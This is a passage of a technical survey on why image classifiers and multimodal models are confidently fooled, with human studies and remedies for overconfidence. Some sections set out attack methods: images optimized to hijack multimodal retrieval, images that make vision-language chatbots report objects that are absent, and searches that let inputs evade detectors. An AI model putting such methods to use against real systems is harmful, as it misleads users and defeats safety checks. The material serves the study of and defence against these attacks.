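Freiberger and colleagues evolved the CLIP image that matches 25 captions at once without using gradients. They also ran two searches with gradients, and both gave stronger images. All three searches maximized the lowest score over the target captions, so the gradient at each step comes only from the caption that currently fits worst. If three captions score 0.41, 0.30 and 0.25, the step raises the 0.25. Once that caption passes 0.30, the gradient comes from the caption that is now lowest.

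One search started from random noise and could change it without limit, while the other started from an existing image and could change each pixel by up to 15/255. Both searches ran for 1,000 steps. Freiberger and colleagues first used the titles of ten famous paintings as captions. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The table gives the scores of the three optimized images on these titles. It also gives the share of real photographs that similar images outscored when the targets were 25 ImageNet classes.

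| Search | Score on the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 target classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Gradient, from an existing image | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.6% |
| Evolution | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.0% |

The image that started from noise still looked much like noise. CLIP scored it 0.24 with the caption "Random noise image" and 0.55 with the title of the *Mona Lisa*.

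The geometry of CLIP's score allows one image to match ten unrelated captions better than the paintings do. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image and caption vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Even if ten caption vectors were all at right angles to each other, the direction of their average would have a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.316, with every one of them. This is about as high as a real painting scores with its own title. Real caption vectors are closer together than that, so an image can score higher. Freiberger and colleagues made images that targeted all 1,000 ImageNet captions at once, and these scored as well as or better than most real photographs.

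They tested two defences besides shifting CLIP's vectors. The first was a separate classifier trained to spot optimized images, using images made by the search that starts from an existing image. It was right 99.01% of the time on a test set in which half the images were optimized. But the test images came from the same procedure as the training images, and they ran no search for images that fool both CLIP and the detector. The second defence trained CLIP to match noise and fooling images to a special caption. This worked on the old fooling image, but a new search against the retrained model found one that scored about as well as real photographs.

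An attacker can also fool a model with an image that still shows people something in particular. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, altered real images by up to 16/255 per pixel so that a search engine would return them for unrelated queries. They averaged the vectors of 100 captions and used PGD to move the image's vector towards this average. In a test with 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, a single altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 captions, while no unaltered image was the top result for more than 102. The limit on pixel changes makes the alteration harder to notice and keeps the image's content, such as an advertisement, readable. The result is therefore not a fooling image in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants to disrupt the search can drop the limit, which makes the attack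 stronger but possibly easier to spot.

### Tests on recent multimodal models

The most direct recent test, *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), used a search without gradients. It adapted the search that changes one pixel at a time to models that turn images into vectors. The search started from a white image, tried 50,000 random changes for each target and kept those that raised the image's similarity to the target. An image counted as a success if it matched its target better than it matched any of 999 others. This worked for 94.1% of ImageNet captions on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and for 87.6% of captions from a set of everyday photographs. The search changed less than 0.3% of the pixel values on average, so people saw a white image with some coloured dots. Images with the same number of random dots succeeded 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

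They also tested DINOv3, a 2025 model that learned from images alone. The target was the average vector of 50 photographs of a class, and the search succeeded for 85.8% of classes. Because DINOv3 learned without captions, the gap between images and captions that Freiberger and colleagues blamed for CLIP's weakness cannot be the only cause. Larger versions were harder to fool with the same number of tries. The success rate was 96.5% for the smallest of three versions and 72.5% for the largest.

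The dotted images usually failed on a different model or after simple edits. Those made for OpenCLIP matched the right target on DINOv3 only 0.6% of the time. Saving the ImageNet images as JPEG files of ordinary quality cut their success on OpenCLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%, and trimming the edges cut it to 4.7%. Gupta and colleagues applied these changes only to finished images. An attacker who knew that a system compresses its inputs could compress every candidate during the search, much as Fort and Whitaker shifted theirs, so these figures do not show that compression is a lasting defence.

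Published tests of multimodal language models, the chatbots that answer questions about pictures, do not measure how often a model confidently names an object in an image that people cannot recognize. The closest result is in *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to make natural-looking pictures in which a model reports an object that is not there. The method starts with a photograph without a knife, for example, and converts it to a CLIP vector. Gradient steps then change the vector to raise the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked about a knife. Two penalties keep the vector close to the original photograph and away from CLIP's vector for the word "knife". An image generator turns the new vector into a picture, and a separate object detector checks that it contains no knife. In one example, the search made the stem of a banana look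 a little like the edge of a blade.

The method succeeded for 29.9% of photographs on Qwen2.5-VL, 28.1% on LLaVA-v1.6 and 32.4% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. The pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL also misled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time, although the search never used that model. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues showed the pictures to people, they answered that the object was absent 89% of the time. The pictures are good evidence that gradient search can make these models report things that most people do not see. But the pictures show ordinary scenes with a misleading detail, and a model that makes this mistake might still decline to name anything in a picture of static.

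## Why networks are certain far from their training data

Evolutionary algorithms, gradient ascent and random pixel changes can all produce fooling images, and they work on networks of quite different designs. This points to a general cause rather than a fault in one network. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the cause lies in how classifiers divide up the space of possible images.

### The size of a class's region

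A classifier has to divide all possible inputs among its classes, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and has learned from cats of 3 to 5 kg and dogs of 10 to 40 kg. Its score for "dog" might be 0.5 × (weight − 7). An animal of 15 kg gets a score of 4, which means 98.2% confidence that it is a dog. An elephant of 5,000 kg gets a score of about 2,500, and the classifier's confidence that it is a dog differs from 100% only after more than a thousand decimal places. Any boundary between 5 and 10 kg would have fit the training data, but the classifier labels everything above its boundary a dog.

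A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so about 10^7,398 different images are possible, and the training set contains 50,000 of them. A classifier with ten classes must give at least one class as the top label for a tenth or more of all possible images. Nguyen and colleagues argued that a synthetic image far inside the region assigned to one class may get high confidence even though it is also far from every real example. They expected that a model would be harder to fool if it also learned how probable each image is, because it could then discount its label for an improbable image.

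A network's top label can have low confidence, so the size of the high-confidence regions has to be measured separately. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) estimates their dimension. An optimizer starts from a training image of another class and can change it only along a few randomly chosen directions. The fewer directions it needs to reach a confident region, the higher the region's dimension. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line almost always meets a random plane but usually misses another random line, because the dimensions have to add up to at least three. On a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach 50% confidence in any class. The confident regions therefore have an effective dimension above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072.

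A region can have many dimensions and still take up little volume, just as a plane has two of the three dimensions of ordinary space but no volume. Random images might therefore seldom land in a region that an optimizer reaches easily. Fort and colleagues also found that the regions had higher dimensions in more accurate networks and in networks with more training data, so better accuracy alone is unlikely to make fooling images harder to find. Averaging several networks was the only improvement that shrank the regions. For small ensembles, the number of directions needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. This fits the result of the evolutionary search against three networks at once, which still succeeded but reached a lower median confidence.

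### Many small contributions

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a more specific explanation, which is that many small changes add up. In a linear model, they can shift the score by ε × m × n, the change per value times the average weight size times the number of values. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with an average weight size of only 0.001 and a change of 8/255 per value, the shift is

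8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

This would raise the confidence in one of two evenly matched classes from 50% to about 99%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.001, they typically move the score by only about 0.012, which takes 50% to 50.3%. A network can therefore be stable under random noise and still be easy to fool. A fooling image can also change each value by more than 8/255. A change of 0.5 per value would move the score by 75.

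Goodfellow and colleagues argued that although deep networks are nonlinear, engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When they steadily changed an image of a handwritten digit in one adversarial direction, the logits followed straight lines with occasional bends and became very large.

Two later papers criticized this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's response bends between an image and its adversarial copy. The path between the two crossed many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction, so the network was not linear over that distance. But the number of bends doesn't show how much the slope changes at each one. If the slopes stay similar, the contributions can still add up.

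*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructed two artificial classes of 100 × 100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. The usual attack on this classifier turned an image of one class into a genuine image of the other, so there were no adversarial examples. Linearity therefore explains how far a score can move, but whether the resulting image looks like the class it scores for also depends on the weights the classifier has learned.

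### Tests on plain noise

If the linear account is right, a classifier should be confident about inputs far from its training data even when nobody has optimized them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on what they called rubbish-class examples, inputs that a person would put in none of the classes. They drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%. Most of their networks were maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

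| Classifier | Training data | Errors on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier, softmax output | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

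The linear classifier made many errors, so the problem does not require a deep network. A softmax forces the class probabilities to sum to one, while separate outputs allow a network to give every class a low probability. The maxout network with separate outputs still failed on most of the noise, so the softmax is only part of the cause.

These inputs were not valid images, since about two thirds of values drawn from this distribution fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. To get a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the noise. This gave the target class at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts on average, and in 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class. They concluded that the long evolutionary searches were unnecessary, except perhaps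 on ImageNet.

### A theorem about ReLU networks

One large family of networks can be proved to be certain far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks whose units use the rectified linear function, ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The family includes networks with convolutions, pooling and the skip connections of a ResNet.

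The theorem concerns what happens when someone multiplies every value of an input x by a growing factor α. The points αx form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. For almost every x, the confidence in some class tends to 1 as α grows. The one condition is that the network must not weight its inputs identically for two classes anywhere, which Hein and colleagues thought hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The proof has four steps:

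1. **The network is piecewise affine.** Each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions.
2. **The ray ends in one region.** Flat boundaries enclose each region, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region therefore cannot come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
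3. **One class pulls ahead.** In that last region, the logit of class i is α × sᵢ + aᵢ, where sᵢ is the weighted sum for x and aᵢ is a constant. Let k be the class with the largest s. Its lead over class i is α × (sₖ − sᵢ) + (aₖ − aᵢ), which grows without limit. Two classes can tie for the largest s only if x lies on one of a finite number of thin surfaces, which is why the theorem says "almost every".
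4. **The softmax turns the lead into certainty.** The confidence in class k is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). Each exponential shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

If an input to a two-class network is already in its last region, where the constants are zero and the logits differ by 2, the confidence is 88%. Multiplying the input by 5 raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, although the larger input contains no new evidence for the class.

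The proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so more data or a better optimizer cannot remove the problem, though either may move it farther from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes a similar point, that the division into regions describes what an architecture can represent, not what training converges to. The problem can matter in practice when an input has no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to models that predict a patient's condition from a brain scan and the time elapsed, and reports that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour only a few years past the observed times.

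### Why temperature scaling cannot help

Engineers often correct overconfident classifiers by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. In the two-class example, a T of 10 reduces the logit difference from 2 to 0.2 and the confidence from 88% to 55%. But the scaled difference still grows in proportion to the input, so it reaches 10 when the input is 50 times larger instead of 5.

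With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so a confidence threshold can separate them no better after scaling than before. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) multiplied noise images by 100 and tried to use confidence to separate them from real images of two CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC was 11.3% both with and without temperature scaling.

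Replacing the confidence with another uncertainty measure doesn't solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several other common measures, including some that compare the predictions of several ReLU networks, also approach fixed values far from the data. Simply adding a class for unfamiliar inputs doesn't help. If the new class's logit comes from the same kind of linear output layer, the theorem applies to it as it does to any other class, and it has the highest logit along only some rays.

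### Networks that become uncertain with distance

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. An RBF network compares the input with stored examples and lets the influence of each one fade with distance. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the logit of class k is the sum over all training examples xₗ of

αₖₗ × exp(−γ × squared distance between x and xₗ)

where αₖₗ is the weight of example l for class k, and γ sets how fast its influence fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. Let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights, added up over all examples. No two logits can then differ by more than A × exp(−γr²), which shrinks rapidly towards zero, and equal logits mean equal probabilities. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once

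r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

For ten classes, with A = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of at least 2.64 from every training example guarantees that all ten probabilities lie between 9% and 11%.

This explains why the RBF network made no errors on noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially changed digits by up to 0.25 per pixel, the network got 55.4% of them wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, its average confidence on unaltered digits was only 60.6%, because a unit that responds only near one point generalizes poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to train deeper networks with similar units, but every model that resisted the attack had a high error even on its training data.

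### Images cannot grow without limit

The ReLU theorem applies as inputs grow without limit, but an image's pixel values cannot exceed 1. Valid images form a box, and every ray leaves the box after a finite distance, perhaps long before reaching its last linear region. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

Hein et al. (2019) took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor by which each image had to be multiplied for a network to classify it with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and ranged from 1.5 (MNIST) to 28.1 (house numbers) for networks trained on other datasets. Networks trained with ACET, a method from the same paper that penalizes confidence on noise, also reached 99.9%, at a median factor of 45.3 on CIFAR-10.

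Hein and colleagues then moved the enlarged images back into the box of valid images by setting every value above 1 to 1. The standard CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them, and the standard networks for the other datasets did on at least 98.7%. At a scaling factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values become 1, so roughly two thirds of the pixels are white and the rest are coloured specks. Finding these images required only a search for the scaling factor, without gradients. But the theorem doesn't explain the high confidence on them, because cutting off the high values moves an image away from its ray, so the evidence for overconfidence inside the box is experimental.

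Networks can also become less certain far from their training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The farther the test inputs were from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the cautious one a model would make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction is about 10% for each class.

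Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the inner layers. The weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training examples vary, and unfamiliar inputs have less of their content in those directions. The signal therefore weakens from layer to layer until the network's constants dominate the output. This is consistent with the theorem, in which enlarging the input also enlarges any remaining signal. It also suggests that optimized inputs give such different results from unfamiliar inputs found by chance because an optimizer searches for the directions to which the network responds, which chance inputs mostly miss. Kang and colleagues listed adversarial inputs among the exceptions to their pattern.

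### Remedies for the far-away problem

One remedy, already common in newer networks, is layer normalization. It rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread for each input, so enlarging the input has little effect on later layers. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that the expected output of an infinitely wide network with one such layer, trained to convergence, stays bounded however far the input is from the data. In their tests on simple curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while networks with layer normalization levelled off.

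A network with bounded logits can still be confident, because a difference of 10 between two logits already gives a confidence of 99.995%. The transformer ViT-B/16 uses layer normalization, but the search that changes one pixel at a time still reached a median confidence of 99.61% on it.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds a class for unfamiliar inputs, designed to score highest far from the training data. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the network's features, while the added class's logit is a positively weighted sum of their squares. For example, with a single feature of size g, an ordinary logit might be 2g and the added logit 0.1g². At g = 10 the ordinary logit is larger, 20 to 10, but at g = 40 the added logit is larger, 160 to 80. Rashid and colleagues proved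 that in a ReLU network the added class has the highest logit far enough out along almost every ray. They trained the added class on 300,000 unrelated images.

They tested this method, PreLoad, on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on more realistic unfamiliar images. The table gives FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs mistaken for familiar ones, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Realistic unfamiliar images |
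|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gaussian model of the network's features | 0% | 38.0% |
| Training for equal probabilities on unrelated images | 100% | 11.7% |
| Added class with an ordinary logit | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

The squared features were responsible for the improvement on the far-away noise. On realistic images, the added class did just as well without them, so the improvement there came from training on unrelated images. Good results on one of these kinds of input are therefore weak evidence of good results on the other.

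Kristiadi and colleagues used a Bayesian approach, which replaces the trained weights with a range of plausible weights and averages the predictions. For two classes, the averaged confidence is approximately the softmax confidence for a logit difference of

M / √(1 + πV/8)

where M is the average difference and V is its variance over the plausible weights. Far from the data, M grows in proportion to α. Small disagreements about the weights grow at the same rate, so V grows with α², and the ratio levels off. In the earlier example, M is 2α. If V is α², the confidence rises from 84.5% at α = 1 to 95.4% at α = 5, and never exceeds about 96.1%. It is bounded, but whether the bound is low depends on how much the plausible weights disagree.

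The proof covers two-class ReLU networks and requires a range of weights only in the last layer. Engineers can add this range after training. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the method on networks with more classes, using noise multiplied by 2,000. On CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% and AUROC rose from 10.9% to 100%. On MNIST, average confidence stayed at 99.9%, and only fell, to 55.6%, with a range of weights in every layer. When the unfamiliar inputs were ordinary pictures of house numbers, the last-layer method raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

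A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), made the variance grow with α³. The ratio then shrinks to zero, and all classes become equally likely in the limit. The extra variance is designed to be negligible near the training data so that it doesn't disturb good predictions there.

That design choice also explains why these remedies don't address ordinary fooling images. They rely on one quantity eventually outgrowing another, so their guarantees begin only at some unspecified distance. A fooling image lies in the same box as the photographs, where the squared features may not yet exceed the ordinary logits and the extra variance may still be close to zero. An attacker can also search against the modified network for images that keep the added class's logit or the variance low, and Rashid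 and colleagues left adversarial inputs to future work. Protecting the network inside the box requires a limit on confidence that holds at stated distances, which some later architectures can certify.

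## What people and networks see in fooling images

Many fooling images contain recognizable features of the class a network assigns them, even though they are far from the photographs it was trained on. The image AlexNet labels "baseball" has red stitching on white, its "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and its "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that someone who knows the label can often see why the network chose it. The evolutionary algorithm that generates the images only has to find features that distinguish a class from the other 999, so it can leave out the rest of the object.

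Many of the evolved images repeat one such feature. CPPNs tend to draw repeating patterns anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand to test whether the repetition affected AlexNet's confidence. In many images the confidence fell, but only slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn the parts of objects rather than how the parts fit together. A network that had learned the overall structure of a fox, for example, should become less confident when an image contains many pairs of fox ears. But they removed elements without rearranging them, so the test is only indirect evidence about structure.

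### Guessing the machine's label

Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not test this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. They recruited 200 people for each experiment and excluded those who did not finish or clicked through too fast.

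The table gives the results for fooling images. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later used the same data to calculate how often the average participant chose the machine's label.

| Task | Participants | Share who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
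|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPPN images: machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same images: machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static images: pick the one that fits a label | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

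In the first task, people preferred the machine's label for 45 of the 48 images. They could have done this by colour alone, for instance by choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob. The second task was meant to rule this out by using AlexNet's second choice as the alternative label. For the blob, this was "pretzel", and pretzels are also golden and curved. Agreement was lower but still above chance.

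Zhou and Firestone did not think that people really recognized the objects, and doubted that people could name them without a list of labels. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but that nobody mistakes for one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot report the difference between looking like a dog and being one, because it has to pick the best label, as the participants did.

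### How the choice of images and labels changes the result

The two measures in the table give very different impressions. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who agreed with the machine on two of the 48 images counted as beating chance, and so did half of those who agreed on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would pass this test even if blindfolded. The actual figures, 88% and 90%, are far higher, so the effect is real, but it is small. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half of the images. Agreement also varied by image: in the "What is this?" task, it was not significantly above chance for 21 of the 48 images and was high for only a few, such as the one labelled "chain-link fence", which looks like a chain-link fence.

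Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with about 200 people in each. In the first, everyone saw the same ten CPPN images with four labels each. For half the participants, the three wrong labels were random, and agreement was 49.8%, about twice the chance level of 25%. For the other half, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, an image with a glowing orange curve, which the network had labeled a volcano, came with the choices "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". Agreement fell to 28.5%. The network had been over 99% confident in its labels when choosing from all 1,000, including these alternatives.

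The choice of image mattered as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which looked most and least like the class. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the images that looked most like their classes, and below chance on those that looked least like their classes. The network was equally confident about both sets.

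They also used gradients to turn random noise into images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified with over 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images at a time, along with photographs of the target class, and had to pick the image that matched the photographs. Participants did no better than chance overall, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance for any single image.

Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, said that he and Zhou had disputed only the words "totally unrecognizable", and that Nguyen had since agreed the phrase might be an overstatement. He added that if researchers choose wrong labels because they fit an image, they should expect other people to agree that the labels fit. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone's 2019 paper had claimed more, including "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine.

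Firestone's objection to the labels is a good one if the question is whether the images contain anything people can use. Four labels that fit equally well would give 25% agreement even if every participant saw the orange curve clearly. But the experiment does show that, for people, the curve only narrows the choice to a handful of objects, while it leads the network to classify the image as a volcano with near certainty. The two sides largely agree on this, since both describe the participants as making educated guesses.

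The gradient-made noise is harder to interpret. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people may miss some patterns because their eyes are limited, not because they have a different idea of what a robin looks like. Chance performance on the noise is consistent with either explanation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that slight adversarial changes to photographs can influence people too, so human vision is not completely insensitive to such patterns.

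Some images may exploit a quirk of one network and so reveal little about networks in general. Dujmović and colleagues therefore selected 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, people again agreed with the networks well above chance. When the wrong labels were based on what other people had suggested for each image, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, which suggests that even the labels the networks shared were not what people saw first.

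### Confidence from a twentieth of the pixels

A network can also be confident about fragments of real photographs that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) called this overinterpretation in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly masked the pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. The remaining pixels kept their original colours.

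The table gives the accuracy of three networks on whole photographs, on these selected pixels and on the same number of random pixels. The last two columns give the accuracy of new networks trained and tested on the same kind of reduced image.

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained on selected 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
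| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were as accurate on the selected pixels as on whole photographs, and slightly more confident. Four people classified 100 such images with 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people looking at whole photographs. A system that defers when confidence is low would therefore classify nearly all of these images itself, although a person would want to see the rest of the picture.

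On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9% of an image's pixels to classify it with at least 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border, away from the object. In a pizza image they included the plate and the table, and in a traffic light image they were in the sky.

### Why meaningless fragments can be valid evidence

Such pixels can be useful evidence within a dataset. Carter and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. A ruler predicts cancer in that collection, so a network that uses it will do well on new photographs from the same source, and its test accuracy will not reveal the problem. Similarly, a few blue pixels along the top of a small photograph could favour "airplane".

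Carter and colleagues concluded from the retrained networks that the selected pixels are real statistical signals of this kind. Retraining also worked when one type of network selected the pixels and another type learned from them. But the first network's answer determined which pixels remained, so their positions may reveal that answer. If the procedure kept the top edge of airplanes and the bottom edge of ships, a new network could tell them apart by which edge was visible, even though every photograph has both. Random selection avoids this problem. Networks that learned from a random 5% of pixels were right about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so even a few scattered pixels carry considerable information about the class.

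*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified new natural photographs well. Removing the fragile patterns behind such images from the training data made networks harder to fool but also less accurate. So at least some of the patterns that fool networks carry information about real photographs.

The training data do not determine which of these signals a network will use. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different starting weights classified the same pixels with only 25.8% accuracy. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, because the pixels had to work for all of them. Randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels during training and testing also increased this number. It lowered ResNet20's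 accuracy by 1.5 points on ordinary photographs but raised it by 6 points on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded ones.

Newer networks can need even less of the image. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that would preserve the top label in 15 ImageNet models. The average was about 5% of the image for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA models and about 24% for three Inception models. Their figure for Inception v3 is well above the 9% that Carter and colleagues found at 90% confidence, even though Kelly and colleagues did not require high confidence. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set, so the sizes depend partly on the method. Carter and colleagues also found that misclassified images needed fewer pixels than correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that they needed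 more, so the number of pixels is not yet a reliable sign that a network is wrong.

### Questions reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found the same behaviour in language models. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, as long as the answer stays the same. One example used a passage about how Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to "did".

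People who saw the passages with the reduced questions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for the full questions. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average length to which a question could be cut without changing the model's answer rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. They did not test whether the leftover words were valid signals. The model still had the passage, so it may have learned which phrases in a passage are likely to be answers and largely ignored the question.

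Similarly, current models can do well on image benchmarks without seeing the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from benchmark questions and found that leading multimodal models still answered many of them correctly, often describing an image that was not there. For every model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images was more than half of accuracy with them. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, but a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model has used the images.

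### People and adversarially trained networks

Gradient ascent on an adversarially trained network can produce recognizable objects, so such networks might be expected to classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They argued that fooling images are a less direct test because classifiers learn to tell objects apart, not to tell objects from non-objects. They therefore used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures with object-like forms, and searched for ones that two networks confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

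Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it. The average had to be 50%, because every answer matched one of the two networks and contradicted the other. No network matched people much more often than the others, though one could have. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so people were not just guessing.

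Seventeen other adversarially trained networks give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) also found a difference when they generated pictures that changed gradually from one concept to another, with classifiers switching labels at a different point from people.

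Reznik and colleagues attributed the gap to the limits of adversarial training, which keeps a network's label stable only within a small distance of each training photograph and does not directly constrain its labels for images farther away. Among the 17 networks, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often.

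## How attacks defeat out-of-distribution detectors

The kind of search that produces fooling images can also alter an out-of-distribution (OOD) input so that it evades a detector. Researchers first used it against detectors of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten they tried. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, then got altered OOD images past two OOD detectors, and Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, did the same with detectors built on large pretrained networks. Figures from 2026 show that undefended detectors are still easy to defeat.

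### The attack as an optimization

If S(x) is the detector score of an image x, an attacker looks for a change δ that solves one of two problems:

for an OOD input: maximize S(x + δ)

for an in-distribution input: minimize S(x + δ)

In both cases, δ must stay within the perturbation budget. The attacker can stop as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

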